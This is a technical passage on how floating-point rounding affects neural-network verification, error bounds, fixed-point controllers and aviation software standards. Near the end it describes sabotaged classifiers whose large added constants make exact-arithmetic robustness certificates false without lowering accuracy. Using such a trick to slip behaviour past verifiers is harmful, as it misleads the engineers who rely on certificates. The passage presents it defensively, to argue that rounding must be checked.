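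*TOPLOC* (2025) lists more causes on GPUs, including library versions and algebraic rewrites that speed up a calculation. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) reports experiments by Yuan and others in which the output of language models changed with the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), the number and type of GPUs, and the number format. The result for one input can therefore depend on how many other inputs are processed with it.

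Libraries can compute a convolutional layer with different algorithms, as well as in different orders. They can treat the convolution as an ordinary matrix multiplication, or use the Winograd method or the Fourier transform. The Winograd method transforms the image and the weights to save multiplications. Both Winograd and Fourier compute different intermediate numbers from matrix multiplication, so their rounding errors are not just those of a reordered sum.

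GPU software often chooses among these methods by timing each once, just before the first run. Other traffic inside the computer can affect which is fastest. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same network on the same input 33 times on one NVIDIA P100. The software used six sequences of methods and produced four different outputs.

### Measured differences between machines

Schlögl and colleagues ran convolutional image classifiers on 75 platforms, each with its own combination of processor type, core count and memory size. The same network and input gave up to 26 different outputs. The 64 platforms without a GPU produced between 3 and 16, depending on the network, but each repeated its own output exactly. On the 11 GPU platforms, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. Schlögl and colleagues traced this variation to the choice of convolution method and ruled out race conditions between parallel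 tasks in their tests, although *TOPLOC* names the scheduling of operations as one possible cause of such variation.

On ordinary processors, the differences in output came mainly from the width of the vector instructions. Using more cores reduced the differences, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions. Nine processor types gave five different outputs with two cores, but three with 16 or more.

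In one comparison of ordinary processors, the same network gave nine different outputs in float32, but only four in float64 and three in float16. Float64 gave fewer because it keeps digits that float32 additions would lose. Float16 gave fewer because it rounds away many of the small differences between machines, but this does not make its outputs more accurate.

The predicted class rarely changed for natural images, but the outputs of language models seem to change more often. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard set-up of one medical language model with a version that ran on two GPUs. The outputs differed for 25.5 per cent of 48,622 medical exam questions and for 46 per cent of 16,407 questions in another collection.

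A language model makes a choice for every token, whereas a classifier makes one per input, so a long answer has many chances for a near-tie, and one changed token can alter everything after it. This probably explains part of the high rate. The comparison also changed both the software and the number of GPUs, so it does not isolate the effect of the order of additions. Even a one-word answer can change. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a yes-or-no question about the 1966 World Cup. Three set-ups of the same model all computed different scores, and one returned a different answer from the other two.

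Some differences between machines have causes other than rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built 100,000 test networks from parts of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on processors from five manufacturers. They counted two outputs as equal if the outputs differed by at most 0.0005 plus a ten-thousandth of the value. NVIDIA's processor agreed with AMD's in 99.8 per cent of cases, with Intel's in 99.6 per cent, with Huawei's in 95 per cent and with Apple's in 86 per cent.

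Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to faulty implementations of individual operations and to different treatment of infinities and NaN. On the Huawei and Apple machines, about 1.1 per cent of the networks also gave different results after PyTorch compiled them for speed. The test networks were randomly assembled and given random inputs, so these rates do not predict how often a particular trained network would differ. They do show that two machines can differ in more than rounding.

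### Bounding the exact output or every possible output

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program might return.

Many verifiers use rounded interval arithmetic to achieve theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues prove that the intervals also bound the deployed program's results if the verifier adds the terms in the same order and format as the program, because the interval then contains the program's rounded result after every addition.

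The argument fails if the program adds the numbers in a different order from the verifier. Suppose the program adds 1, 1 and 2^24 in float32. A verifier that starts with 1 + 1 gets 2, and then 2^24 + 2. Both results are exact, so its interval contains only the exact sum, 2^24 + 2. A program that starts with 2^24 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2^24, which is outside the interval.

More advanced methods have the same problem. For a sum of constants, DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to the same interval calculation, so DeepPoly's float32 certificates also depend on the order of additions. DeepZ, a related method, widens its intervals slightly more, but it still misses a possible result when the sum contains 2^24 and nine ones.

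A verifier could instead add the numbers in the order that gives the smallest result, which is a lower bound for every other order. But no simple rule finds that order. Adding the largest numbers first, for example, can fail. With 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2^24 + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2^24 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the orders with the smallest and largest results is NP-hard in general. Other researchers have proved that the closely related problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard.

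They also show that the designer of a malicious network can exploit such differences to hide unwanted behaviour from a verifier. They conclude that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, because verification would otherwise require too much computation.

### A bound that ignores the order

The worst-case bound for dot products gives reason for more optimism, because it holds for every order and so removes the need to search for the worst one. For the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32, the magnitudes add up to 2^25 + 1. There are two additions and no multiplications, so the bound is

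g_2 × (2^25 + 1) ≈ 2^-23 × 2^25 = 4.

The exact sum is 1, and the program returns 0 or 1 depending on the order, so the actual error is at most 1. The bound is valid but loose, since it allows any result from about −3 to 5.

The same bound is almost exact in the example where interval arithmetic fails. The magnitudes of 1, 1 and 2^24 add up to 2^24 + 2, which gives a bound just above 2, and the program's error can be exactly 2. A much smaller bound would therefore have to use the order of the additions or the individual terms.

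Murray's certifier uses a bound that holds for any order of operations, so it issues fewer certificates rather than taking more computing time. Szász and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no method that was sound when the order varies. Murray's results suggest that such a method is practical for fully connected ReLU networks in float32, although the machine-checked part of the proof covers only one order.

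The bound still depends on how the program computes the sum. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) use a similar bound in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks*. They explicitly assume that the machine rounds to nearest, that fast-math is off, and that libraries follow the IEEE standard except that they may reorder a sum.

Overflow needs separate attention because it can depend on the order of operations. In float16, 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 gives infinity when evaluated from left to right, but 60,000 if the subtraction is done first. Murray's overflow check bounds the sum of all the magnitudes, so a sum that passes cannot overflow in any order.

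| Difference between machines | Does the order-free bound cover it? |
|---|---|
| Vector width, number of cores, order of additions | Yes |
| Fused multiply-add | Yes |
| Sum divided among several GPUs | Yes, if the partial sums stay in the same format |
| Subnormal numbers replaced with zero | Yes, with a larger absolute error term |
| Winograd or Fourier convolution | No, these methods need their own bounds |
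| Shorter format for the inputs or running total | No, the analysis has to include the extra rounding |
| Faulty implementation of an operation | No |

### Fixing the order of operations

An engineer who knows the exact order of operations can use tighter bounds. Szász and colleagues note that interval methods become practically sound if the program is deterministic and the verifier follows its order, format and rounding rules. In tests by Schlögl and colleagues, every platform without a GPU reproduced its own outputs, so this approach is realistic for a program that runs on one known processor.

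Fixing the order of operations sacrifices speed and flexibility. TensorFlow has a setting that selects the first available convolution method instead of the fastest, but different GPUs support different methods, so their outputs can still differ. A new compiler, library or processor can also change the order, and the engineer then has to check whether the proof still applies. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021) describes a similar burden for self-driving cars, where engineers would have to track every software driver version to replay the control system's decisions exactly.

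Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, examine the problem from Airbus's perspective. Companies usually train networks on large GPU clusters, but the program embedded in an aircraft's much smaller computer has to make the same predictions as the trained model. The group favours field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure. Engineers can inspect the whole design, including the order of operations, and predict how long each calculation will take.

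### Sums that do not depend on the order

Another remedy is to change how the program adds. Pairwise summation reduces the number of roundings that affect each term. Kahan summation estimates the digits that each addition loses and adds them back at the next step. Both usually make a sum more accurate, but its last digits can still depend on the order of the additions.

Exact summation makes the result independent of the order of the additions. The program keeps its running total in a register wide enough to hold every digit of every term, so it rounds only once, when it converts the final total back to floating point. The products being summed may still contain rounding errors, but these are the same in every order.

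Geyer and colleagues estimated how fast an FPGA could run ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier. For each method, they looked for the fewest bits at which the network chose the same class as a float32 reference on all their test images. The table gives the estimated images per second with and without the chip's dedicated arithmetic blocks.

| Arithmetic | Bits needed | Images per second, general logic only | Images per second, with arithmetic blocks |
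|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point, simple sum | 13 | 156 | 243 |
| Floating point, exact sum | 11 | 155 | 144 |
| Fixed point, one rounding per sum | 13 | 434 | 1,106 |

The bit counts cover the significand for floating point and the digits after the binary point for fixed point. On general logic, exact summation is almost as fast as a simple sum because the network needs two fewer bits. With the arithmetic blocks, it is about 40 per cent slower. The group did not build pairwise or Kahan summation because it estimated that both would need more hardware than the exact method. All the speeds are theoretical upper limits, based on how many arithmetic units would fit on the chip.

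### Fixed-point networks with proved error bounds

Fixed-point arithmetic was the fastest option in the table. It stores each number as an integer, with the binary point in a fixed position. With f bits after the point, neighbouring numbers are 2^-f apart, whatever their size. Addition is integer addition, which is exact unless it overflows, so the order does not matter. Multiplication doubles the number of bits after the point, and the program has to round the extra ones away. It can round after every product or once at the end of the sum, which is more accurate.

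The number of bits strongly affects the result. Geyer and colleagues also tested versions of their networks with 8-bit integers, a common choice for small devices. ResNet18 chose the same class as the reference for only 85.8 per cent of the images, and a smaller network for MNIST digits did so for 54.7 per cent. The number of bits needed also depends on how the program rounds. ResNet18 needed 13 bits after the point with rounding to nearest, but 18 to 21 when the program cut off the extra digits.

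These tests cover only the images the group tried. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) instead proves a bound on the output error for every input in a given range. Its tool, Aster, takes a trained network, the range of each input and a maximum output error. It assigns each operation enough bits to keep the output within that error.

Aster first uses interval arithmetic to find how large each number can become, which determines the bits before the binary point. It then uses mixed-integer programming to find the fewest bits after the point that keep the total error within the limit. The constraints also prevent rounding errors from causing overflow. Lohar (2023) explains in *Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis* that Aster gives all the dot products in one layer the same number of bits to keep the optimization problem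 small. Finally, Aster chooses the bits for the weights and intermediate products so that each dot product meets its own error limit.

One test network, with four inputs and 500 hidden neurons, controls a simple model of a car. Its first input ranges from −0.6 to 9.55, which takes five bits for the sign and the whole part. In a 32-bit number this leaves 27 bits after the point, and cutting off further digits causes an error of at most 2^-27. For a maximum output error of 0.001, Aster took less than 50 seconds to set number lengths between 18 and 34 bits, while Daisy, a general tool for numerical programs, took more than 2.7 hours. On an FPGA, Aster's version ran in 27 clock cycles and Daisy's in 178.

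This kind of guarantee can complement existing safety proofs. Lohar and colleagues note that proofs about neural controllers usually assume exact arithmetic but can allow for a limited disturbance. If a proof tolerates an output error of 0.001, Aster can provide the missing premise that the program's error stays within that limit.

Aster handles only fully connected networks with ReLU or linear activations, and its developers tested it on controllers. Deep image classifiers are probably much harder to handle. When Geyer and colleagues applied a related proof method to ResNet18, the error bounds grew from layer to layer until they were useless in practice.

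Integer arithmetic does not guarantee identical results on every device either, because two devices can add the same integers exactly and then rescale or round the total differently. *The Integer Alibi* investigates these differences in language models that use 8-bit integers. An engineer therefore has to specify the rounding and rescaling steps as precisely as the sums.

### Accepting outputs within a tolerance

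Some users cannot control the hardware, for example when they rent computing power. Yao and colleagues developed a system for checking that a provider ran the agreed model. Since two machines can return different numbers even when both run the model correctly, the system accepts any result within a tolerance. If a user disputes a result, the two sides compare intermediate values to narrow the disagreement to one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. They then check that operation against its own tolerance.

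One version of the tolerance is the worst-case rounding bound for the operation, and the other is based on measurements. To set the measured version, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs, recorded the largest differences for each operation and multiplied them by three. For transformers, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. The system added about 0.3 per cent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

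Neither version bounds the error of the whole network. Yao and colleagues consider such a bound impractical for deep models, so they check each operation separately. Small deviations can still add up to a different output. When they deliberately altered intermediate values of Qwen3-8B within the worst-case tolerances, the output changed in up to 2.4 per cent of attempts. No attempt within the measured tolerances changed the output, but measurements on 50 inputs cannot guarantee this for every input.

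For a certified classifier, the margin gives a more direct way to set a tolerance. The class cannot change if every score on a new machine differs from the original machine's by less than half the certified margin. Tests can confirm that the scores are this close for individual inputs, but extending the certificate to the new machine requires a proof for the whole region.

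## When the rounding error can be ignored

An engineer who ignores rounding may have proved that the deviation is smaller than the slack in the requirement, measured the deviation and found it small, or simply assumed that it is small. The slack is the margin by which the exact network meets the requirement. If an output must stay below 1 and the exact network never goes above 0.9, the slack is 0.1.

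A formal guarantee requires a proof, because a certificate covers every input in a region, while measurements cover only the inputs tried. Even a very large number of trials can miss rare failures. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studied networks that tell an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. A search that worked backwards from possible collisions usually found a real failure in under a minute. By contrast, 1.5 million simulations of random encounters between aircraft with converging altitudes found an average of 0.07 failures. Rounding did not cause these failures, but inputs with unusually large rounding errors could be just as rare.

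Researchers often assume that the rounding error is small. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert note in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) that many safety proofs for controllers assume ideal sensing, actuation and computation to keep the analysis simple.

### What the usual argument depends on

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) gives the usual argument for ignoring rounding error. A classifier that has learned to distinguish clearly between its classes is "extremely robust to low-precision evaluation".

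The rounding error can often be ignored, but this depends on several conditions, each of which holds for many networks and fails for some. The sums have to be short enough for the number format, and the activations should not add much rounding error. The layers must not amplify errors much, large terms must not cancel, and nothing may overflow. The requirement also has to leave some slack, the weights have to come from a trusted source, and the engineer has to know how the machine executes the program.

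The length of the sums is the easiest to check. With 3,072 inputs, nu is about 0.0002 in float32 and 1.5 in float16, so the same network can satisfy the premise in one format and fail it in the other.

Many networks that process data over time don't meet the premise about activations. Murray's theory requires an activation function to act on each neuron separately, return zero at zero, have a Lipschitz constant and cause no rounding. ReLU meets all four conditions. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), returns 0.5 at zero and needs a rounded exponential, so it fails two of them. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common type of recurrent network, use the sigmoid. Their rounding errors can still be tiny, but an engineer cannot use Murray's proof to show it.

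Overflow can affect a program whose ordinary rounding errors would be tolerable. In *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations*, Banerjee, Lohar and Ghosh (2026) simulated nine conventional automotive controllers in float16 and float32. They scored each controller by adding up the squared deviations of the system and the squared control effort, so a lower score is better. For six controllers, the score was 3 to 37 per cent lower in float32. For the other three, float16 returned infinity or NaN.

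Banerjee and colleagues attribute two of these failures, both in cruise-control systems, to overflow and the accumulation of rounding errors. They think the third, in a servo-motor controller, probably arose because that system needs strong control effort. However, all three costs were above 340,000 in float32, more than five times the largest float16 number. If the program also added up the cost in float16, the cost could have overflowed even if the controller still worked. The experiment therefore does not show how badly the controllers themselves performed in float16.

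The dot-product bound holds for every order of additions, so knowing the execution does not require knowing the exact order. The premise that the execution is known fails when a software library switches to a method the bound does not cover, such as Winograd convolution, or when an operation contains a bug.

### When errors feed back

In the networks that Murray certified, a rounding error passes through a fixed number of layers and then has no further effect. In a recurrent network or a controller, the result of one step influences the next, so errors can accumulate for as long as the system runs.

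*Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) derives a bound for networks that simulate a physical system by repeatedly taking their own last prediction as input. The paper applies it to prediction errors, but the same algebra works for rounding. If every step adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after n steps is at most

e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

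The next table shows this bound for e = 10^-7, roughly the rounding error of a few float32 operations on numbers near 1.

| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 × 10^-7 | 2.0 × 10^-7 | 2.0 × 10^-7 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-5 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 × 10^-6 | 0.014 | 190 |

If a loop halves the accumulated error at each step, the total never exceeds twice the largest rounding error a single step can introduce. But if the loop amplifies the accumulated error by even ten per cent at each step, a float32 rounding error can grow larger than the signal within 200 steps.

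More precise arithmetic delays this growth but does not stop it. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) measured the growth while running a recurrent network backwards to recover its earlier states. When the backward steps did not amplify errors, the relative error stayed below 10^-5 in float32 throughout. In another version, errors grew by a factor of 1.42 per step and passed 0.001 after 44 steps in float32 and 101 steps in float64. Float64 has 29 more significant bits, and growth by a factor of about √2 uses up one bit every two steps. The extra bits should therefore last about 58 steps, close to the 57 observed.

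Many recurrent networks shrink old errors as they run forwards. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) added noise to the internal state of several models and tracked it over later steps. Models of the Mamba family, a recent type of recurrent network, reduced the noise at every step because they let everything in the state fade, including useful information. Another network needed weights that kept its internal states far enough apart to distinguish, and those weights also amplified the noise.

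Networks that use the delta rule can correct errors more selectively, because each update compares the stored value with the new one and corrects the difference. *STEPQuant* (2026) introduced a single 8-bit rounding error into such a model and then ran 7,936 updates without further rounding of this kind. When the correction of that error was switched off, the total squared error in the later outputs was almost 19 times as large. The test used only four input sequences, but the error was larger in all of them.

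Rounding errors can also accumulate in a loop that doesn't amplify them. Between 1 and 2, float16 numbers are about 0.00098 apart. If a program stores the number 1 in float16 and adds 0.0004 at every step, rounding to nearest returns 1 each time. After 1,000 steps the exact total is 1.4, but the stored number is still 1. *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026) shows that this error grows in proportion to the number of steps. With stochastic rounding, the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of steps. But rounding to nearest usually causes less error when the updates are larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

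The simplest remedy is to keep the recurrent state in a precise format, even if the rest of the program uses a shorter one. *ReplaySSM* (2026) describes a program that updates a high-precision state and reads a low-precision copy only to compute outputs. The copy's rounding error then affects one output and does not carry into later states, however long the sequence is.

A controller in a car can also correct the effect of an earlier rounding error in its next command, because the sensors measure the car's actual speed. In this case, L describes the controller and the car together. If the controller stabilises the car, old errors die out over time and rounding leaves only a small, persistent deviation. Whether this deviation is safe depends on how close to the limit the requirement lets the car go.

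### Requirements with and without slack

In the three-layer example, float32 rounding moves the output by at most 3.7 × 10^-4. Suppose a sensor error moves the input by 10^-3. Each of the three layers can double this distance, so the output can move by up to 8 × 10^-3, about twenty times the rounding bound. If the requirement leaves a slack of 0.05, both errors together fit easily within it, and rounding hardly matters.

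If the slack is only 0.0082, the sensor error alone still fits within it. Adding the rounding error, whose bound is only a twentieth of the sensor error, could bring the total error to almost 0.0084, so the engineer can no longer prove that the program meets the requirement.

Some requirements leave no slack for rounding error. Suppose an output must never exceed 1, and the network reaches 1 for some input in exact arithmetic. Any upward rounding error at that input breaks the requirement, and using float64 only makes the violation smaller. An engineer can fix this case by adding a final operation that replaces every value above 1 with 1, since this operation causes no rounding.

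Teuber and colleagues describe a case where the safety rule itself has to change. A robot drives towards a wall, and its controller chooses a new speed v every T seconds. At a distance p from the wall, any speed from 0 to p/T is safe in exact arithmetic, because the robot cannot pass the wall before its next decision. At p = 0, only v = 0 is safe, and any upward error in v causes a collision. If the robot can only move forwards, braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still push it into the wall eventually.

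If the robot can also drive backwards, the controller can correct such errors. Teuber and colleagues tested this with a simple formula in place of a network:

v = 9.5 − 1 / (0.01 × (p + 10)).

At the wall, this gives v = −0.5, so the robot backs away. Suppose the position sensor reads 0.25 too high and the robot's actual speed is 0.25 above the formula's output. The formula then gives about −0.256, so the actual speed is about −0.006 and the robot still does not move towards the wall. Teuber and colleagues proved that the robot remains safe for an unlimited time if neither error exceeds 0.25 and each interval lasts one second.

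The generated 32-bit fixed-point program had a rounding error of at most 5.37 × 10^-6, about 46,000 times smaller than the tolerance, so an engineer can ignore it. Because the margin was so large, a program that used at most 17 bits per number was also safe, and it needed 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

The same group found a similar flaw in a published safety proof for a neural network that controls a car's distance from the car in front. The rule behind the proof let the car get so close that it could avoid a crash only by braking at exactly the maximum rate. The rule would have been unsafe if the car braked slightly less hard. Teuber and colleagues changed the rule and proved that the network obeyed the new one even with a bounded error in its commands.

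A second version of this network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. Near a boundary between two choices, a very small error can change the decision. No number format prevents this, so the researchers examined where the decision can change. A changed decision is harmless wherever both choices are safe. They proved that the network remains safe if no output deviates by more than 0.01, and a 32-bit fixed-point program met this limit.

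Allowing for errors made the network proofs slower, but not prohibitively so. The proof for the first car network took 9.3 minutes instead of 2, and the proofs for two aircraft collision-avoidance networks took 19 to 27 minutes instead of 16 to 19. Generating each fixed-point program took one and a half to two hours. The proofs cover rounding in the controller, but rounding in the verifier could still affect them, because they rely partly on nnenum, which Murray lists among the verifiers that treat their own calculations as exact.

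Slack also depends on the floating-point format. Banerjee and colleagues require a controlled speed to settle within a band around its target, typically 1 to 5 per cent on either side. For a target of 20 km/h, a 1 per cent band allows a deviation of 0.2 km/h. Their bound on the rounding error in one step of the cruise controller is 0.146 in float16, which would take up almost three-quarters of this allowance. In float32 the bound is 0.0000174.

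They use this difference to decide when the controller can run in float16. Their optimiser uses the rounding bounds for both formats to search for a schedule that keeps the speed within its band. For cruise control, the resulting schedule switched between the two formats. It had almost the same cost as float32 throughout and took 19 per cent less time. An engineer may therefore be able to ignore float16 rounding during part of a manoeuvre but not the rest.

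### Rounding compared with other errors

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) compared rounding errors with prediction errors in neural networks for helicopters. One of these networks is an LSTM that estimates the aircraft's weight. On 4,288 test samples, its average prediction error was 0.053 and its largest was 0.55, in the network's own units. The group then ran the network in other formats and compared the outputs with those of the trained float32 model. Meeting all the accuracy requirements meant that no output could differ by more than 0.008.

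| Format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 6 × 10^-7 | Yes |
| float32 | 7 × 10^-7 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 4 × 10^-4 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 2 × 10^-3 | Yes |
| float16 | 3 × 10^-3 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 2 × 10^-2 | No |
| bfloat16 (8 significant bits) | 2 × 10^-2 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 3 × 10^-2 | No |

The average prediction error is about 75,000 times the largest float32 difference. Float64 appears no more accurate than float32 because the model used for comparison ran in float32. The output of generated float32 code on a small embedded processor also differed by at most 7 × 10^-7.

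The comparison is less reassuring for the shorter formats. The difference caused by 10-bit integers is more than half the average prediction error. Float16 passes, but possibly by a smaller margin than the table suggests. The limit of 0.008 comes from the strictest requirement, a minimum R² of 0.83, where R² measures how much of the variation in the true weights the predictions explain. The trained model scored 0.841. Valot and colleagues convert this slack into a limit using the average signed prediction error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel.

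In the worst case, rounding would push every prediction further from the truth. The formula would then have to use the average absolute error, which is about three times as large here. A rough calculation from the published figures lowers the limit to about 0.003, which is also the largest difference measured for float16, but float32 would still pass easily.

Wrong decisions can be a much more serious problem than rounding. The collision-avoidance networks that Bak and Tran studied would be unsafe even without rounding errors. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and aircraft that followed every command immediately, and the networks still caused near mid-air collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the system turned it back into that path.

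Bak and Tran tested the same networks with coarsely rounded inputs, using a grid of 250 feet for positions, steps of 50 feet per second for speeds and steps of 1.5 degrees for headings. They proved that an aircraft using them would avoid collisions if it flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the other aircraft flew straight. At the system's maximum range of about 60,000 feet, float32 stores a distance to within 0.002 feet, a tiny error compared with the 250-foot grid.

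Rounding the inputs also makes the rounding inside the network easier to handle. The grid leaves a finite number of inputs, and Bak and Tran could run the network on every input that mattered. Those runs include the network's rounding errors, so the proof needs no separate bound for them. The proof applies only if the deployed program also rounds its inputs to the grid and gives the same answers as the program they ran.

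Rounding error can also be compared with sensor noise. Bhola and Duraisamy suggest that a computed result is reliable if the uncertainty in the input is larger than the backward error, the smallest change to the input that would explain the rounding. Delmas and colleagues propose a similar criterion for aircraft software. When the criterion is met, better arithmetic would add little to what the engineer knows about the true state of the world. A guarantee needs a stricter comparison, because if covering sensor noise already takes up all the slack in the proof, none remains for rounding error, however small.

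### Why a small error still has to be shown to be small

These comparisons can help engineers decide which errors to reduce first, but they do not justify leaving rounding out of a proof. For example, a robustness certificate can be true even if the network chooses the wrong class, so large prediction errors do not make rounding irrelevant to the certificate.

Murray's searches found no false certificates for ordinary images at the standard radii in normally trained networks. Murray accepts that an exact-arithmetic certifier is sound for such networks in practice, but "only because the rounding errors are tiny", which the certifier never checks.

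Murray's sabotaged networks show why the check matters. In the MNIST version, one layer adds a constant of one million and the next removes it. At that size, float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding the constant to a neuron's value of 0.7 gives 1,000,000.6875. The multiplications and additions in the output layer then cause further errors in proportion to the huge values, and those errors remain after the program subtracts the constant's effect.

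The sabotaged network classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent for the original. The exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but for 24 of them Murray found an image within the certified distance that the program classified differently. The same search refuted 204 certificates (2.5 per cent) in the Fashion MNIST version and 370 (7.9 per cent) in the CIFAR-10 version. These counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples.

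Neither an accuracy test nor the exact-arithmetic certifier would therefore have exposed the sabotage. Comparing float32 with float64 outputs would probably have revealed it. This comparison is worth running even when the engineer cannot prove a bound, but it can miss a network whose errors are large only for unusual inputs.

Large terms can also cancel without sabotage. Suppose a program stores positions in metres from the centre of the Earth, so the values are about 6.4 million. Float32 numbers of this size are half a metre apart. If a network subtracts two such positions to find the distance to an obstacle, the result can be wrong by half a metre, even though the subtraction is exact. Storing positions relative to the vehicle avoids the problem.

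For a fully connected ReLU network in float32, Murray's certifier can check the size of the rounding error in milliseconds per input, so there is little reason to assume it instead. For the LSTM that estimates a helicopter's weight, Valot and colleagues measured the deviation only on the test set and leave a proof of the limit to future work. They also suggest bounding the probability that the deviation exceeds the limit, which might require a special way of sampling the inputs. Such a bound would be stronger evidence than a test on a few thousand samples, but it would still allow some inputs to exceed the limit.

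## How aviation standards treat numerical accuracy in conventional software

DO-178C, the main software standard in civil aviation, requires developers to check how their code uses floating-point arithmetic, but it sets no limit on rounding error, so developers have to choose one and justify it to the certification authority. Airbus and NASA have tried tools that prove such limits for conventional flight software. Some of the tools' methods also suit neural networks, although a network performs far more operations than the programs Airbus and NASA analysed.

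### The standard and its levels

RTCA, an American industry body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE write the DO-178 standard together. Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace its history in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The first version appeared in 1982, revision B in 1992 and revision C in 2011. EUROCAE publishes the same content as revision C under the name ED-12C.

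A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems gives each program a level from A to E, according to the worst effect a fault in it could have. Level A has the strictest objectives and level E has none. The standard lists the objectives for each level and largely leaves the choice of technique to the developer.

AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a guide from a company that sells programming tools, describes how developers get from system requirements to a running program. They refine the system requirements into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and translate these into source code, which a compiler turns into the executable program. At each step, they have to check the result against the requirements above it. A control formula is usually first written as a requirement in exact arithmetic, and rounding first appears in the code.

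### The accuracy objective

Section 6.3.4.f of DO-178C requires developers to verify that the source code is accurate and consistent. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a page from a maker of analysis tools, names several items that this check has to cover:

| Item | Typical danger |
|---|---|
| Stack and memory usage | The program runs out of memory |
| Worst-case execution time | A result arrives too late |
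| Fixed-point overflow and resolution | A number leaves its range, or a small change disappears |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Rounding, overflow or NaN corrupts a result |
| Uninitialised variables | The program reads a variable before giving it a value |

DO-178C mentions floating-point arithmetic, which DO-178B did not. Pothon (2012) points out in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the standard only names its new items and does not describe them. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for reviewers that does not set policy, advises the agency's engineers to evaluate whether developers have accounted for inaccuracies from floating-point errors.

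Revision C also requires developers to assess how the compiler, its options and the hardware affect the worst-case execution time. These can also change numerical results, for example when a fast-math option regroups a sum, but the added requirement covers only timing. An engineer who wants to assess the compiler's effect on accuracy has to do so under the floating-point item.

DO-248C, a companion volume of questions, answers and short papers, includes discussion paper 17, *Usage of Floating-Point Arithmetic*, which recommends design and coding constraints that guard against specific weaknesses of floating-point numbers. Pothon explains that the paper addresses issues that projects had often met under the accuracy objective. Its recommendations are not additional objectives. EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists DO-248C in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using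 EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* as a supporting document that clarifies the standard.

### Where the numerical limit comes from

The limit on numerical error has to come from what each system needs. An error of 0.001 may be harmless in a number on a cockpit display, but not in a calculation that feeds its own result back for hours. Holloway and Graydon observe that the standard's argument for safety relies fundamentally on the system requirements. If the requirements limit the error in a computed angle to 0.01 degrees, the developer can subtract the other known errors and use the rest as an allowance for rounding.

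If the system requirements contain no such figure, the software developers may have to add one as a "derived requirement". The standard's examples include a scaling limit for fixed-point numbers. The developers have to record why each derived requirement exists and send it to the engineers responsible for the system's safety assessment. A rounding tolerance chosen by a programmer should probably go through the same process, because the programmer may not know how the rest of the aircraft reacts to an error of that size.

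Some programming languages can enforce part of such a requirement. In Ada, a programmer can declare the minimum number of decimal digits a variable needs, and the compiler rejects the program if the target computer has no format with that many. This controls the precision of each stored number, but not the error that accumulates over many operations.

Approval under DO-178C therefore means that the developer gave the authority acceptable evidence for this program and its requirements. It does not imply any particular accuracy. The accuracy objective matters for levels A to C, because at level D the developer does not have to submit the source code as evidence.

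### Proofs as evidence

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, gives guidance for developers who want to use a mathematical proof as evidence. It covers theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges wide enough to contain every possible run of a program. DO-333 accepts only sound methods as formal analysis, and it uses "sound" in the same sense as designers of neural-network verifiers do.

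The supplement, as quoted by AbsInt, also warns that formal methods give assurance only for what the formal model includes, so "defining the limits of the model is essential". The developer has to justify each method as correctly defined and appropriate for its objective.

The model behind an exact-arithmetic robustness certificate leaves out rounding, so the developer has to state this limit and provide other evidence about the rounded program, such as a proved bound on the deviation. If the only other evidence is tests, the authority has to decide whether they are enough.

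A proof about source code may not hold for the executable program. For example, a compiler that regroups additions could invalidate a proof that assumes a fixed order. DO-333 lets developers use a proof about source code as evidence about the executable if they can show that compilation preserves the proven property.

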